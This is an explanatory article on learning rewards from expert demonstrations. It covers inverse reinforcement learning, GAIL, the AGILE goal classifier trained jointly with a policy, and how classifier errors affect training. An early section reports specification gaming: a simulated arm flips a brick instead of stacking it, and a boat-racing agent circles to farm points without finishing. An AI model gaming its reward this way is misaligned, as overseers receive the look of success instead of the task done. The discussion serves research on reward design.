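# Training a reward model and a policy together from expert demonstrations and the agent's own data

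## Learning a reward from expert behaviour, up to 2016

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a number called the reward scores the result, and training makes well-scored behaviour more likely. Supplying that number is hard for many tasks, and one family of methods gets it from examples instead of a written rule. Engineers collect records of an expert doing the task well, train a classifier to tell those records from the program's own attempts, and use the classifier's output as the reward. The program and the classifier train in alternation, each on data that depends on the other. The best-known form dates from 2016 and comes from simulated robot control. By 2025 researchers were training language models in much the same way. The classifier is trained to treat the program's attempts as examples of failure, even after the program has begun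 to succeed.

### One task and its vocabulary

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot arm that has to reach for a red Lego brick, grasp it and stack it on a blue one. The robot has nine degrees of freedom, six in the arm and three in the fingers.

The *state* is the situation of the arm and the bricks at a given moment, described by joint angles, brick positions and perhaps a camera image. The *policy* maps the state to an action, usually by giving each possible action a probability. Reinforcement learning improves only the policy. A *rollout* is one stretch of behaviour produced by the current policy, for instance everything the arm does from its starting position until the time runs out. The *reward* is a number attached to each step of the rollout, or only to its end. The *return* is the sum of the rewards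 over the rollout, often with later steps counting for less, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

An *expert demonstration* is a recorded example of the task done well. It may be a full trajectory, with every state and action, or just a picture of the end result. For a language model, it may be a good answer. The expert can be a person or another program.

### Why people would rather not write the reward

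*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that was meant to stack a red brick on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red brick's bottom face. The agent turned the red brick upside down, which raised the bottom face, and never stacked the bricks. A better rule would also require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick, but each added condition closes only a loophole that someone has already thought of.

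OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent playing a boat-racing game in which the score came from hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It scored about 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

For other tasks, it is hard to write a reward at all, even before any loophole appears. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians, the kerb and a slight preference for the middle lane. Although they could drive, they doubted that they could assign exact weights to these factors. Even pushing a peg into a hole needs a non-trivial reward if the robot sees only camera pixels, as Gleave and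 Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In all these cases it is easier to demonstrate the task than to score it, and OpenAI listed learning from demonstrations first among its suggested remedies.

### Copying the expert's actions

The simplest way to use demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*, which trains the policy to predict the expert's action from the state, as one would train an image classifier. It uses no reward and needs no trial and error, and it can work very well with plenty of demonstrations.

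Behavioural cloning trains the policy only on states the expert visited. If a robot arm closes its fingers a centimetre too early and knocks a brick sideways, which the expert never did, the recordings don't show what to do next, and the following action is likely to be worse. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound, under which a policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square by assuming that the policy never recovers from its first error and adding up the steps that remain. Under that assumption, a policy with an error rate of one in a thousand loses about 4.9 steps on average in a 100-step task and about 368 in a 1,000-step task,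 which is seventy-five times the loss for ten times the length.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner runs its policy, the expert gives the right action for each state the policy reached, and the learner trains again with those answers added to the data. The loss then grows only in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover quickly from the learner's mistakes. This condition matters because *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid a loss that grows with the square of T, even if it can query the expert as it learns. DAgger also needs an expert available throughout training, so recorded demonstrations alone are not enough. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes compounding errors as a reason for robots to carry out several actions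 per decision, and DAgger as a standard remedy.

### Working back from behaviour to reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward the expert could have been pursuing, then trains a policy on it. Because the policy practises in the environment, it can learn to recover from its own mistakes. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes this as learning why the expert acts instead of how.

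Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features, such as "has just hit another car" or "is in the middle lane". Their algorithm summarises any policy by the average amount of each feature it collects, with later steps discounted, and then loops:

1. Find weights under which the expert beats every policy tried so far by the widest possible margin.
2. If the margin is tiny, stop.
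3. Otherwise, run reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and go back to the start.

Step 1 is a classification problem. Abbeel and Ng note that it matches a support vector machine, a standard classifier, with the expert labelled +1 and every policy the learner has produced labelled −1. The learner's own behaviour therefore served as the negative class in 2004, twelve years before the method that popularised this arrangement.

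One difficulty with this approach is that behaviour does not determine the reward. Many rewards make the same policy optimal, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). For example, every policy is optimal for a reward of zero everywhere. Some of the ambiguity is harmless (doubling a reward does not change which policies are optimal), but Gleave and Toyer warn that rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well can differ on states the demonstrations never reach, and a policy may well reach those states. Maximum causal entropy, a popular way to choose among these rewards, picks the one whose policy matches the expert on the measured features and is otherwise as random as possible. Abbeel and Ng guarantee that their algorithm's final policy does nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own unknown reward, even if the algorithm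 never finds that reward.

The other difficulty is cost. Step 3 is a complete reinforcement-learning run, and the loop repeats it for every guess at the reward.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned whether learning a finished reward function first was worth the computation when the aim is a policy that acts like the expert.

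Ho and Ermon first worked out mathematically what policy results from inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning. Its *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each combination of state and action, is close to the expert's. The penalty that the designer places on candidate rewards determines what "close" means. With no penalty the match has to be exact, which is useless in practice because a few demonstrations omit nearly every combination, and the policy would have to avoid all the omitted ones. Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that lets closeness be measured by training a classifier to tell whether a given state and action came from the expert or the agent.

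This is the arrangement of a generative adversarial network, which *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced for images. A generator makes pictures, a classifier tries to separate them from real ones, and each improves against the other. In GAIL, the 2016 method, the policy takes the generator's place. The classifier is usually called the discriminator. *Reward classifier* is the more general name for a model trained to tell success or expert behaviour from the rest, whose output becomes the policy's reward. Other papers call it a critic or a judge.

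D is the classifier's output, a number between 0 and 1, with values near 1 meaning "expert". Ho and Ermon use the opposite convention, and a cost instead of a reward. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) uses the same convention as this account. One round of training goes as follows.

1. Run the current policy and record its rollouts. There are now two streams of data, the fixed demonstrations and the fresh rollouts.
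2. Adjust the classifier to lower its cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log D over the expert's data plus the average of −log(1 − D) over the agent's data.
3. Score every step of the rollouts with the updated classifier, and take −log(1 − D) as the reward.
4. Change the policy a little to raise its expected return, then throw the rollouts away and start again.

The reward in step 3 is the agent's half of the classifier's loss in step 2. With natural logarithms, a step scored 0.01 gets a reward of about 0.01, a step scored 0.5 gets 0.69, and one scored 0.99 gets 4.6. Because the reward is never negative, an agent that receives it at every step can increase its total simply by making the rollout last longer. Żołna and colleagues gave the reward only at the end of each episode, partly to avoid this survival bias.

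For step 4, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimization, which limits how far the policy can move in one update because a large step on a noisy gradient can ruin the policy. Their objective also allows a bonus for randomness in the policy, though they needed it on only one task. More importantly, each round takes just one small step with the classifier and one with the policy, which requires less computation than solving a whole reinforcement-learning problem for each candidate reward, as older methods did.

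Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. They trained expert policies on each task's true reward, then gave the learner demonstrations sampled from those policies but not the reward. With one demonstration of balancing a pole on a cart, behavioural cloning scored 72 and GAIL scored 200, the maximum. With 80 demonstrations on a simulated humanoid, cloning scored about 1,397, GAIL about 10,201 and the expert roughly 9,575. Cloning did better than GAIL on Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm. With four demonstrations, cloning scored −11 on average, GAIL −67 and the expert −4.

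GAIL needs little expert data but a lot of data from the agent. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs, so the humanoid run started with about 4,000 expert pairs. It then used 1,500 rounds of 50,000 pairs each from the agent, or 75 million in total. Ho and Ermon say that the method is not especially efficient in its use of the environment. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call GAIL seminal and trace a wide range of later adversarial methods back to it.

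### The best possible classifier

What should the classifier output if it is as good as it can be? Goodfellow and colleagues answered this for images, and the argument carries over unchanged. Fix one state-action pair x. Let p_expert be how often x turns up in the expert's data and p_agent how often it turns up in the agent's, with the two streams weighted equally. The best output at x is the value of D that maximises

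p_expert · log D + p_agent · log(1 − D).

Set the derivative to zero:

p_expert / D − p_agent / (1 − D) = 0.

Multiply out, and p_expert · (1 − D) = p_agent · D, which gives

D = p_expert / (p_expert + p_agent).

The second derivative is negative everywhere between 0 and 1, so this is a maximum. If the expert does x three times as often as the agent, D is 0.75. If they do it equally often, D is 1/2, however good or bad x is for the task. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) uses the same calculus and reaches the same limit of 1/2.

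Back to the Lego bricks. Suppose the classifier looks only at how an attempt ends, every demonstration ends in a proper stack, and the agent's stacks are indistinguishable from the expert's. Then p_expert for "stacked" is 1, p_agent is the agent's success rate, and the ideal classifier behaves like this:

| Agent's success rate | D for a finished stack | Reward for it, −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|
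| 1% | 0.990 | 4.62 |
| 10% | 0.909 | 2.40 |
| 50% | 0.667 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 0.526 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.69 |

A successful stack in the bottom row of the table is as good as one in the top row, but its reward is less than a sixth as large. This drop does no harm in this idealised case. As long as the agent sometimes fails, a failed attempt scores 0 and receives no reward, so success is always rewarded more than failure. The agent's average reward per attempt rises from about 0.05 to 0.69. Once the agent's success rate is exactly 100%, neither the demonstrations nor its own data contain failures, so the formula no longer determines what a failure should score.

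In imitation, the goal is for the classifier to output 1/2 everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the ideal classifier's loss equals log 4 minus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. Raising this loss therefore brings the agent closer to the expert, until the classifier can do no better than chance. The proof assumes unlimited data and a classifier that reaches its optimum at every round, and a neural network trained on 4,000 expert examples meets neither condition.

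### Wrong labels and wrong scores

People use these classifiers both to tell whether the expert or the agent produced a piece of behaviour, as in GAIL, and to judge whether an attempt at a task, such as stacking bricks, succeeded. These two uses are easily confused. A classifier used to judge success can be wrong in several ways, and the later history is hard to follow unless each has its own name.

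A *false positive* is a failure that the reward classifier scores as a success. If the classifier's score depends almost entirely on the height of the red brick, an upturned brick may score 0.9.

A *false-negative label* marks a success by the agent as a failure in the classifier's training data. This data error occurs before the classifier computes anything, and the policy never receives the label directly.

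A *false-negative reward* occurs when the trained classifier scores an agent's success as a failure. The policy then learns to avoid behaviour it should repeat.

A false-negative label and a false-negative reward are different events, and either can occur without the other. In the 50% row of the table, half of the agent's attempts are good stacks labelled as negatives, so a third of all the stacks in the training data carry the wrong label. The ideal classifier still gives a stack 0.667 and a failure 0, because the correctly labelled demonstrations outweigh the mislabelled successes, so there are no false-negative rewards. A false-negative reward can occur without a false-negative label on the agent's very first success. If every demonstration shows the arm coming in from the left, and the agent stacks the brick from the right, the classifier may score the result near zero although no success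 has yet entered its data under the wrong label. Żołna and colleagues use "False Negatives" to mean successful agent episodes in the negative training data, which are false-negative labels in the terms used here. Experiments are needed to determine whether, and when, bad labels lead to bad rewards.

The labels follow from step 2 of the training loop. GAIL has no test of success, so it cannot separate the agent's good rollouts from its bad ones and labels them all negative. In the humanoid experiment, that means all 75 million pairs, including those from the final rounds, when the policy was scoring as well as its expert. The labels correctly identify who produced each pair, but using them to identify failures assumes that everything the agent does is a failure. Żołna and colleagues observe that this assumption is safe at the start of training, when the agent always fails and any success in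 the data must have come from the expert.

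## The AGILE system of 2018, a goal classifier and a policy trained side by side

GAIL's classifier learns to recognise one expert doing one task. In May 2018, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues applied a similar arrangement to an agent that has to follow many different instructions, in *Jointly Learning "What" and "How" from Instructions and Goal-States*. They expanded the work later that year in *Learning to Follow Language Instructions with Adversarial Reward Induction*, and the final version appeared in 2019 as *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*. The system is called AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples).

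Rewards are harder to write for an agent that follows instructions, because each instruction needs its own test of success. A programmer can write code to check whether an agent in a simulated room has found a red tomato, but nobody has a convincing program for checking "fold the towels" or "set the table". Almost anyone can judge those results by looking, so AGILE learns from examples of results.

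### What the system learns from

Each expert example in AGILE pairs an instruction with a *goal state*, a state of the world that satisfies the instruction. The example contains no actions or starting state. Most instructions have many goal states (a red circle can be above a blue square almost anywhere on a grid), and the expert data include only some of them. The agent also gets a stream of practice tasks, each with an instruction and a starting state but no solution.

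AGILE trains two neural networks that share no weights. The reward classifier takes an instruction and a state and outputs a number D, which is near 1 if the state looks like a goal state for that instruction. The policy takes the same two inputs and chooses an action. Bahdanau and colleagues describe this as separating what an instruction requires from how to carry it out. They expected the "what" to carry over to new situations better than the "how", and tested this by reusing the classifier after changing the environment.

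### One cycle of training

Sixteen copies of the program run in parallel, fifteen to train the policy and one to train the classifier. An attempt at an instruction, called an episode, lasts 30 steps and consists of two rollouts of 15 steps. Each of the fifteen policy workers repeats this loop:

1. Take a practice task.
2. Follow the current policy for 15 steps.
3. Run the classifier on every state along the way. The reward for a state is 1 if D exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise.
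4. Update the policy from those rewards, synchronise weights with the other workers, and continue the episode or start a new one.

Meanwhile, the classifier worker does the following:

1. Follow the current policy on a practice task, and store each instruction and state in a buffer with room for 100,000 pairs.
2. Draw 128 pairs from the expert data as positives.
3. Draw pairs from the buffer and keep 128 as negatives, after discarding the highest-scored ones because they may be successes.
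4. Adjust the classifier to lower its cross-entropy loss on these pairs, as in GAIL.
5. Clip the classifier's weights.

The buffer holds about 3,300 episodes of 30 states each, so its contents change as the policy improves. Bahdanau and colleagues also tried letting all the workers fill it, and performance stayed the same.

They found the clipping in step 5 crucial. For each unit in the network, the worker computes the square root of the sum of the squares of the unit's incoming weights. If the result is more than 1, the worker divides each of those weights by it. Incoming weights of 3 and 4, for example, give 5 and become 0.6 and 0.8, while weights of 0.3 and 0.4 give 0.5 and stay as they are. This limits how sharply a unit can react to a small difference in its input.

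The policy's objective is the expected value of

Σ γ^(t−1) · [D(c, s_t) > 0.5],

plus a small bonus for randomness. Here c is the instruction, s_t is the state at step t, and the square bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 when it is false. The discount γ is 0.99, so later rewards count slightly less. Because the agent collects the reward at every step it spends in a rewarded state, it gains by arriving early and staying. If the classifier is right about the goal, an agent that gets there at step 12 and stops collects 19 rewards before discounting, and one that gets there at step 24 collects 7. The agent can't gain by dragging an episode out, as it could with GAIL's reward, because every episode has the same length. However, all 19 of those goal states also go into the buffer from which the classifier's negatives come.

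### How AGILE differs from GAIL

In AGILE, the correct label depends on the instruction. A grid with a red circle above a blue square is a success if the instruction asks for that arrangement and a failure if it asks for the reverse, so the classifier needs to learn what the words mean as well as what the expert's results look like.

AGILE's classifier also classifies states rather than the pairs of states and actions used in GAIL, which makes expert data easier to collect. Earlier methods that learned instructions from full demonstrations usually assumed that the demonstrator and the agent had the same set of actions. AGILE's examples are goal states, so they could be images that people have labelled, regardless of who or what produced the scene.

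The drawback is that a single state doesn't always show whether the agent followed the instruction. Żołna and colleagues give the example of "pick up a box in front of you", where "in front" refers to the agent's position at the start. In another of their tasks, moving a ball next to a key counts as different from moving the key next to the ball, although both can produce the same final image. They therefore gave their classifier a memory of the whole trajectory, and noted that earlier work had used only instructions that can be checked from the final observation.

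Finally, AGILE's reward is either 0 or 1, while GAIL's is graded. In the idealised brick-stacking example, the classifier's output for a good stack fell towards 0.5 as the agent improved, and GAIL's reward shrank with it. AGILE's reward would stay at 1 as long as the output was above 0.5, so a gradual decline in the classifier's confidence wouldn't affect it at first. If the output reached 0.5, the reward would drop straight to 0.

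It isn't clear how much the threshold matters in practice. Bahdanau and colleagues first argued that it was better than a "GAIL-style" reward of log D. They later realised that the reward Ho and Ermon used is −log(1 − D) once converted to AGILE's convention. They had not tried AGILE with that reward but expected it to work.

### Spatial relations on a five-by-five grid

Bahdanau and colleagues tested the system in GridLU, a simulated 25-cell grid world named after SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's language-understanding program of the early 1970s. The grid contains blocks that are circles, triangles or squares, in red, blue or green. The agent moves one cell at a time and can pick up a block, carry it and put it down. Both networks receive the whole grid as a colour image of 56 by 56 pixels. The agent changes colour when it is carrying something, so the image shows the full state of the grid.

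The main task, GridLU-Relations, has 990 instructions. Of these, 840 ask for one block to be directly north, south, east or west of another, as in "put a red circle north of a blue square". The other 150 concern the agent's position relative to a block. An instruction can describe a block by shape, colour or both, which gives 15 possible descriptions. The researchers defined "north of" as the cell immediately above, not anywhere higher up the grid, and AGILE had to learn this from the examples.

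The researchers also wrote a program that checks exactly whether an instruction has been satisfied. They used it to measure AGILE's success from the final state of each episode and to supply the true reward to the comparison agents, but never to reward AGILE. AGILE's policy and the comparison agents all learned with the reinforcement-learning algorithm A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). Every agent trained for 500 million steps, or nearly 17 million episodes, and the reported results are averages over five runs.

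With the best setting of the filter that discards high-scored negatives, AGILE succeeded in 99.5% of episodes. It learned the task more easily than plain A3C, which had unlimited access to the true reward, and the researchers suspect that the classifier's early false positives helped. A3C improved a great deal, reaching 99.9%, when they added reward prediction, an extra training task in which the agent replays the states just before a reward and predicts whether the reward will come.

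In most of the experiments, the networks had some help with language because the instructions were formal expressions with a known structure. The system assembled each network to match that structure, drawing on twelve modules that included one for "red", one for "circle" and one for "north of". In a separate test, a more ordinary network read the instruction as a sequence of symbols and still reached 97.5%.

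AGILE needed many examples to do this well. With 8,000 goal states, about eight per instruction, it succeeded roughly 60% of the time, far above chance. Its best performance required more than 100,000 goal states (130,000 according to an appendix, or about 130 per instruction). These results somewhat overstate how well AGILE would do in practice, because the researchers reported the highest success rate reached at any point in training for each dataset size, and a user without a program to check success wouldn't know when to stop training.

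Another experiment left 10% of the instructions out of both the expert data and the practice tasks. AGILE did as well on them as on the rest, and Bahdanau and colleagues conclude that it had learned a general interpretation of the language. The held-out instructions contained no new words, but the result is good evidence that AGILE could recombine words it knew. Bahdanau and colleagues also mention that differently written instructions can be equivalent, such as "the agent is east of the square" and "the square is west of the agent". Almost any instruction in this language can be reversed in that way. If the 10% was a simple random sample, about nine in ten of the held-out instructions had an equivalent in the training data, which makes the test easier than it sounds.

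### Arranging blocks without a written reward

GridLU-Relations had a true reward to compare against, but a system like AGILE is meant for tasks without one. For GridLU-Arrangements, the researchers deliberately wrote no program to check success. The agent had to move four square blocks into a shape such as a line, a circle or a "snake", anywhere on the grid and in any orientation. The 36 instructions, made from nine shapes with or without one of three colours, had about 390 million correct goal states in total. The expert data contained 100,000 of these, roughly one in 4,000.

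Half of the episodes had only the four blocks the agent needed, and the other half added four blocks in a colour the agent was supposed to ignore. The researchers trained ten policy-classifier pairs from different random starting points, chose the pair whose policy earned the most reward from its own classifier, and judged the final states of 200 episodes by eye.

The chosen agent built the right shape in 58% of the episodes overall, with 92% success with four blocks and 24% with eight. In the crowded episodes it tended towards the correct shape, but the unwanted blocks got in its way and it could not recover. Its success with four blocks shows that the classifier had learned enough about loosely defined shapes to train a policy that could make them. The failures with eight blocks seem to come more from the difficulty of moving blocks around obstacles than from a misunderstanding of the shapes,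 though 200 final states are too little evidence to be sure.

The 58% is the score of one pair selected from ten, so it doesn't indicate how often training succeeds. The selection method is also unreliable, because a policy can earn a high reward from its classifier either because the policy is good or because the classifier gives high rewards too easily. Here, visual inspection was the only way to distinguish the two cases, and any user without a true reward would face the same problem.

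### Using the classifier again after the world changes

Bahdanau and colleagues trained AGILE on GridLU-Relations and then made every red square immovable. The agent could still follow nearly all the instructions, but sometimes had to do so differently. For example, to get a red square next to a blue circle, it now had to bring the circle to the square. Each instruction still meant the same thing, so in principle the classifier needed no change.

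Success on instructions that mention a red square fell from 98% to 52%. The researchers then froze the classifier and continued to train the policy in the changed world, with the classifier as its only source of reward. Success rose to 69.3%. The policy could therefore learn something new from the classifier's rewards without more expert examples, but it recovered only about 17 of the 46 percentage points it had lost. The result alone doesn't show whether errors in the classifier or the difficulty of relearning the movements prevented a full recovery.

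Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, doubted that a classifier like AGILE's can be reused as a reward. They argued that adversarial training does not guarantee that a policy trained on the classifier in a new environment will behave like the expert. They tested this in 76 simulated houses with instructions such as "go to the cup" or "move the cup to the bed", comparing AGILE with a version of GAIL and with their own method, a form of inverse reinforcement learning. For GAIL and their own method, they computed the best policy exactly, using the known dynamics of each house. AGILE learned its policy by trial and error. The last row of the table gives results for a reward fitted directly to the true reward. All figures are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

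| Reward and training method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGILE, trial and error | 18.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 |
| GAIL, exact computation | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, exact computation | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Fitted to the true reward, exact computation | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

AGILE solved some of the navigation tasks and none that involved moving an object. Its low scores are weak evidence about its classifier, because trial and error did badly in these houses with any reward. Even with a reward fitted to the true one, trial and error solved less than 10% of the tasks unless Fu and colleagues added guidance computed from full knowledge of the house. GAIL's results are more informative, because its classifier matched inverse reinforcement learning on the training tasks but fell eight points behind in new houses. This supports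 Fu and colleagues' argument, although the evidence is about GAIL's classifier and not AGILE's.

### What a small grid can and cannot show

In GridLU the researchers could measure the classifier's errors by checking every reward against the truth (its accuracy peaked at 99.5%), which is impossible in the situations AGILE is meant for. They could also change a single rule of the world while keeping everything else fixed, and run each experiment for half a billion steps. The experiments are good evidence that joint training can work.

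The grid also removes several difficulties. A red circle in GridLU is always the same patch of pixels, and the expert's images look just like the agent's, so the classifier can't tell them apart by lighting or camera angle. Bahdanau and colleagues expected that in a three-dimensional world with a first-person view, the agent would have to handle differences in perspective between the expert's images and its own, and learn to ignore its own body when it was in the picture. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) used a jointly trained, language-conditioned classifier in a simulated 3D playroom. The paper warns that with such rich images, a classifier can memorise the exact colour of a few pixels in one demonstration and ignore what is happening in the scene. The researchers randomly distorted the images during training to discourage this.

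Judging from video whether a real robot had completed its task was still hard for models in 2026. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. Given an instruction and a recording, each model judged whether the robot had succeeded. The best model's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 0.77, where guessing gives 0.50. The models did well when success depended on which object had moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success depends on whether parts have made contact. AGILE's classifier had an easier job because it judged a single kind of task, had trained on more than 100,000 examples of it, and didn't have to detect details as hard to see as a peg stopping just short of its hole, since no GridLU instruction depends on them.

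Large errors occur on simple tasks too. In *RoboReward* (2026), the model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored two attempts at "pull the drawer out". It gave five out of five to an attempt in which the robot collapsed beside the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and two out of five to one in which the robot opened the drawer.

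## Why early false positives can speed learning

AGILE learned the main GridLU task faster than plain A3C, even though A3C's reward was always correct. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* attributes this to the classifier's early false positives, which give the policy something to learn from and become rarer as the classifier improves. Bahdanau and colleagues compare this progression to a curriculum, in which easy exercises come before hard ones.

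They used their checking program to count the classifier's mistakes. Over the first 20 million of the 500 million training steps, false positives made up 20–50% of rewards, depending on how many high-scored negatives the filter discarded, and false negatives made up less than 3%. Since AGILE gives every state a reward of 0 or 1, these are most likely percentages of all states. If they were percentages of positive rewards only, even a 50% false-positive rate would only double the number of positive rewards the policy should see, so rewards would still be rare if they were rare to begin with.

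A classifier that has only partly learned the task can make errors on this scale. If a red circle and a blue square are placed at random on two of GridLU's 25 cells, the circle is directly north of the square one time in 30. A classifier that has learned that the blocks must touch (corners included), but not in which direction, would accept 24% of the arrangements, so about 21% of all arrangements would be false positives. Nobody has checked whether AGILE's classifier learned that the blocks must touch before it learned the direction.

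### A lenient reward in a corridor

For example, an agent might start in the middle of a corridor with six moves, each one cell to the left or right. The task is to finish six cells to the right, so every move has to go right. An untrained policy that picks directions by coin toss succeeds once in 64 attempts on average. In a batch of 16 attempts, it has a 22% chance of getting any reward, and it learns nothing from a batch without rewards.

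Suppose a lenient classifier also rewards the agent for finishing two cells short. Six more of the 64 possible sequences end there, so the agent gets a reward in 11% of its attempts, and the chance of at least one reward in a batch of 16 rises to 84%. The extra rewards are all false positives, but they still make moving right more likely, because an agent that finishes two cells short has gone right five times out of six.

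The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points the frequency of reward rises for each extra percentage point in the policy's chance of moving right. This rate is roughly how strongly training pushes the policy toward moving right.

| Chance of moving right | Rewarded, exact | Rewarded, lenient | Push, exact | Push, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 11% | 0.19 | 0.94 |
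| 70% | 12% | 42% | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 83% | 33% | 74% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 95% | 74% | 97% | 4.6 | 1.2 |

At first, the lenient reward pushes the policy to improve five times as strongly as the exact reward does. The two are equal once the policy succeeds in a third of its attempts. After that, the exact reward works better because the lenient one rewards near misses as much as successes. So it helps to start lenient and become strict later, as the curriculum hypothesis proposes.

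This depends on where the false positives are. Suppose the classifier wrongly rewards the agent for finishing four or more cells to the *left*. Rewards are again much more common than under the exact test, but the initial push is now 0.19 − 0.94 = −0.75, so the policy learns to move left, away from the goal. Once it moves right only 10% of the time, its chance of reaching the real goal is one in a million.

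### Reward shaping

*Reward shaping* means adding rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal. Luo, Kasaei and Schomaker (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Reaching using Continuous Curriculum Learning*, take inspiration from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who taught a pigeon to bowl by rewarding any behaviour that went roughly in the right direction.

One kind of shaping never changes which policy is best, according to a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell that *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′, where γ is the discount. In the corridor, the potential could be the agent's distance to the right of its starting point. Without discounting, each step right then adds 1 to the reward and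 each step left subtracts 1, so the agent gains nothing by pacing back and forth.

Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that AGILE's classifier learns some form of shaped reward, but nothing guarantees that its false positives work that way. An agent that stays in a wrongly accepted state collects as much reward as it would at the goal, so it has no incentive to move on. If the classifier stopped changing then, the agent could stay there permanently. The error can therefore help only if the classifier later corrects it.

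### What AGILE's learning curves support

The classifier's errors may well have helped. The AGILE policy and plain A3C used the same learning algorithm and settings. The classifier affects the policy only through rewards, which differ from the true rewards only when the classifier is wrong. If the gap between the learning curves is more than chance variation over five runs, reward errors are therefore the likely cause. The helpful errors were probably false positives, because it is hard to see how missed successes would help.

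This doesn't establish why the false positives helped. They may have led towards the goal, as in the corridor. They may also just have kept the agent exploring: the classifier accepts an arrangement, the agent repeats it until the classifier learns to reject it, and then the agent tries something else. Bahdanau and colleagues could have tested this by using the checking program to remove the false positives before they reached the policy, or to add similar ones to A3C's true reward. They ran neither experiment, so the curriculum explanation remains a hypothesis based on learning curves.

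Some of their other curves fit this explanation poorly. The *anticipated negative rate*, ρ, is the share of the agent's data that AGILE keeps as negatives after discarding the highest-scored examples. With larger values of ρ, the classifier became accurate sooner and the policy learned faster at first, though both deteriorated later. Most of the early errors were false positives, so a more accurate classifier presumably made fewer of them. If leniency were the main reason for a quick start, the policy should have started more slowly with larger values of ρ. This is only a hint, because the classifier and the policy affect each other and ρ changes more than the number of false positives.

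False positives also weren't necessary for fast learning. A3C matched AGILE when it was also trained to predict rewards, even though its reward contained no errors. Reward prediction helps the network learn more from each true reward, rather than supplying more rewards as a lenient classifier does. True rewards weren't extremely rare in GridLU either. In about a quarter of the training tasks, the agent only had to move onto or next to a block, which random movement would often achieve within 30 steps on such a small grid.

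### Loosening the test on purpose

Experiments with lenient rewards give more direct evidence. Fournier, Chetouani and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated two-jointed arm to touch a target. One agent always had to come within 0.02 units. Another had a tolerance of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 or 0.05, drawn at random for each episode. Over ten runs, the second agent did better when tested at 0.02, although it had practised at that tolerance less. A third agent practised whichever tolerance its performance was changing fastest on, and it did better still. It concentrated on the loose tolerances for about 150,000 steps and then on the strict ones. Since the random mixture already helped, part of the benefit came from leniency itself rather than the order of the tolerances.

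Luo and colleagues steadily tightened the tolerance for success while training a simulated robot arm to bring its hand to a random position and orientation. The tolerance started at 0.25 (in metres for position and radians for angle) and shrank over 2,500 of the 3,000 rounds of training. When the arm got a positive reward only for success, an agent trained on the strict test from the start had almost nothing to learn from and never succeeded, while the agent with the shrinking tolerance succeeded 71.5% of the time in simulation and 70.5% on a real arm. The improvement was much smaller, from 95.0% to 98.2%, when the reward also reflected the distance to the target.

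These results show that the proposed mechanism can work, but under more favorable conditions than AGILE's. The researchers chose the false positives, which were all near misses. They also gave the policy the current tolerance as an input, so it could learn that the same position may succeed under one tolerance and fail under another. AGILE's policy is not told how strict its classifier is. Fournier and colleagues add that their result may depend on a special feature of accuracy, which is that any movement that passes a strict test also passes every looser one.

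### Experiments in which false positives did more harm

In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) compared false-positive and false-negative rewards on a task where a robot arm had to move its hand to a target point in three-dimensional space. They flipped each negative reward to positive with a fixed probability in one version, and each positive reward to negative in the other. They trained the same algorithm at several error rates, with two random seeds. The agent still learned with a very large false-negative rate, but its performance fell sharply as the false-positive rate rose.

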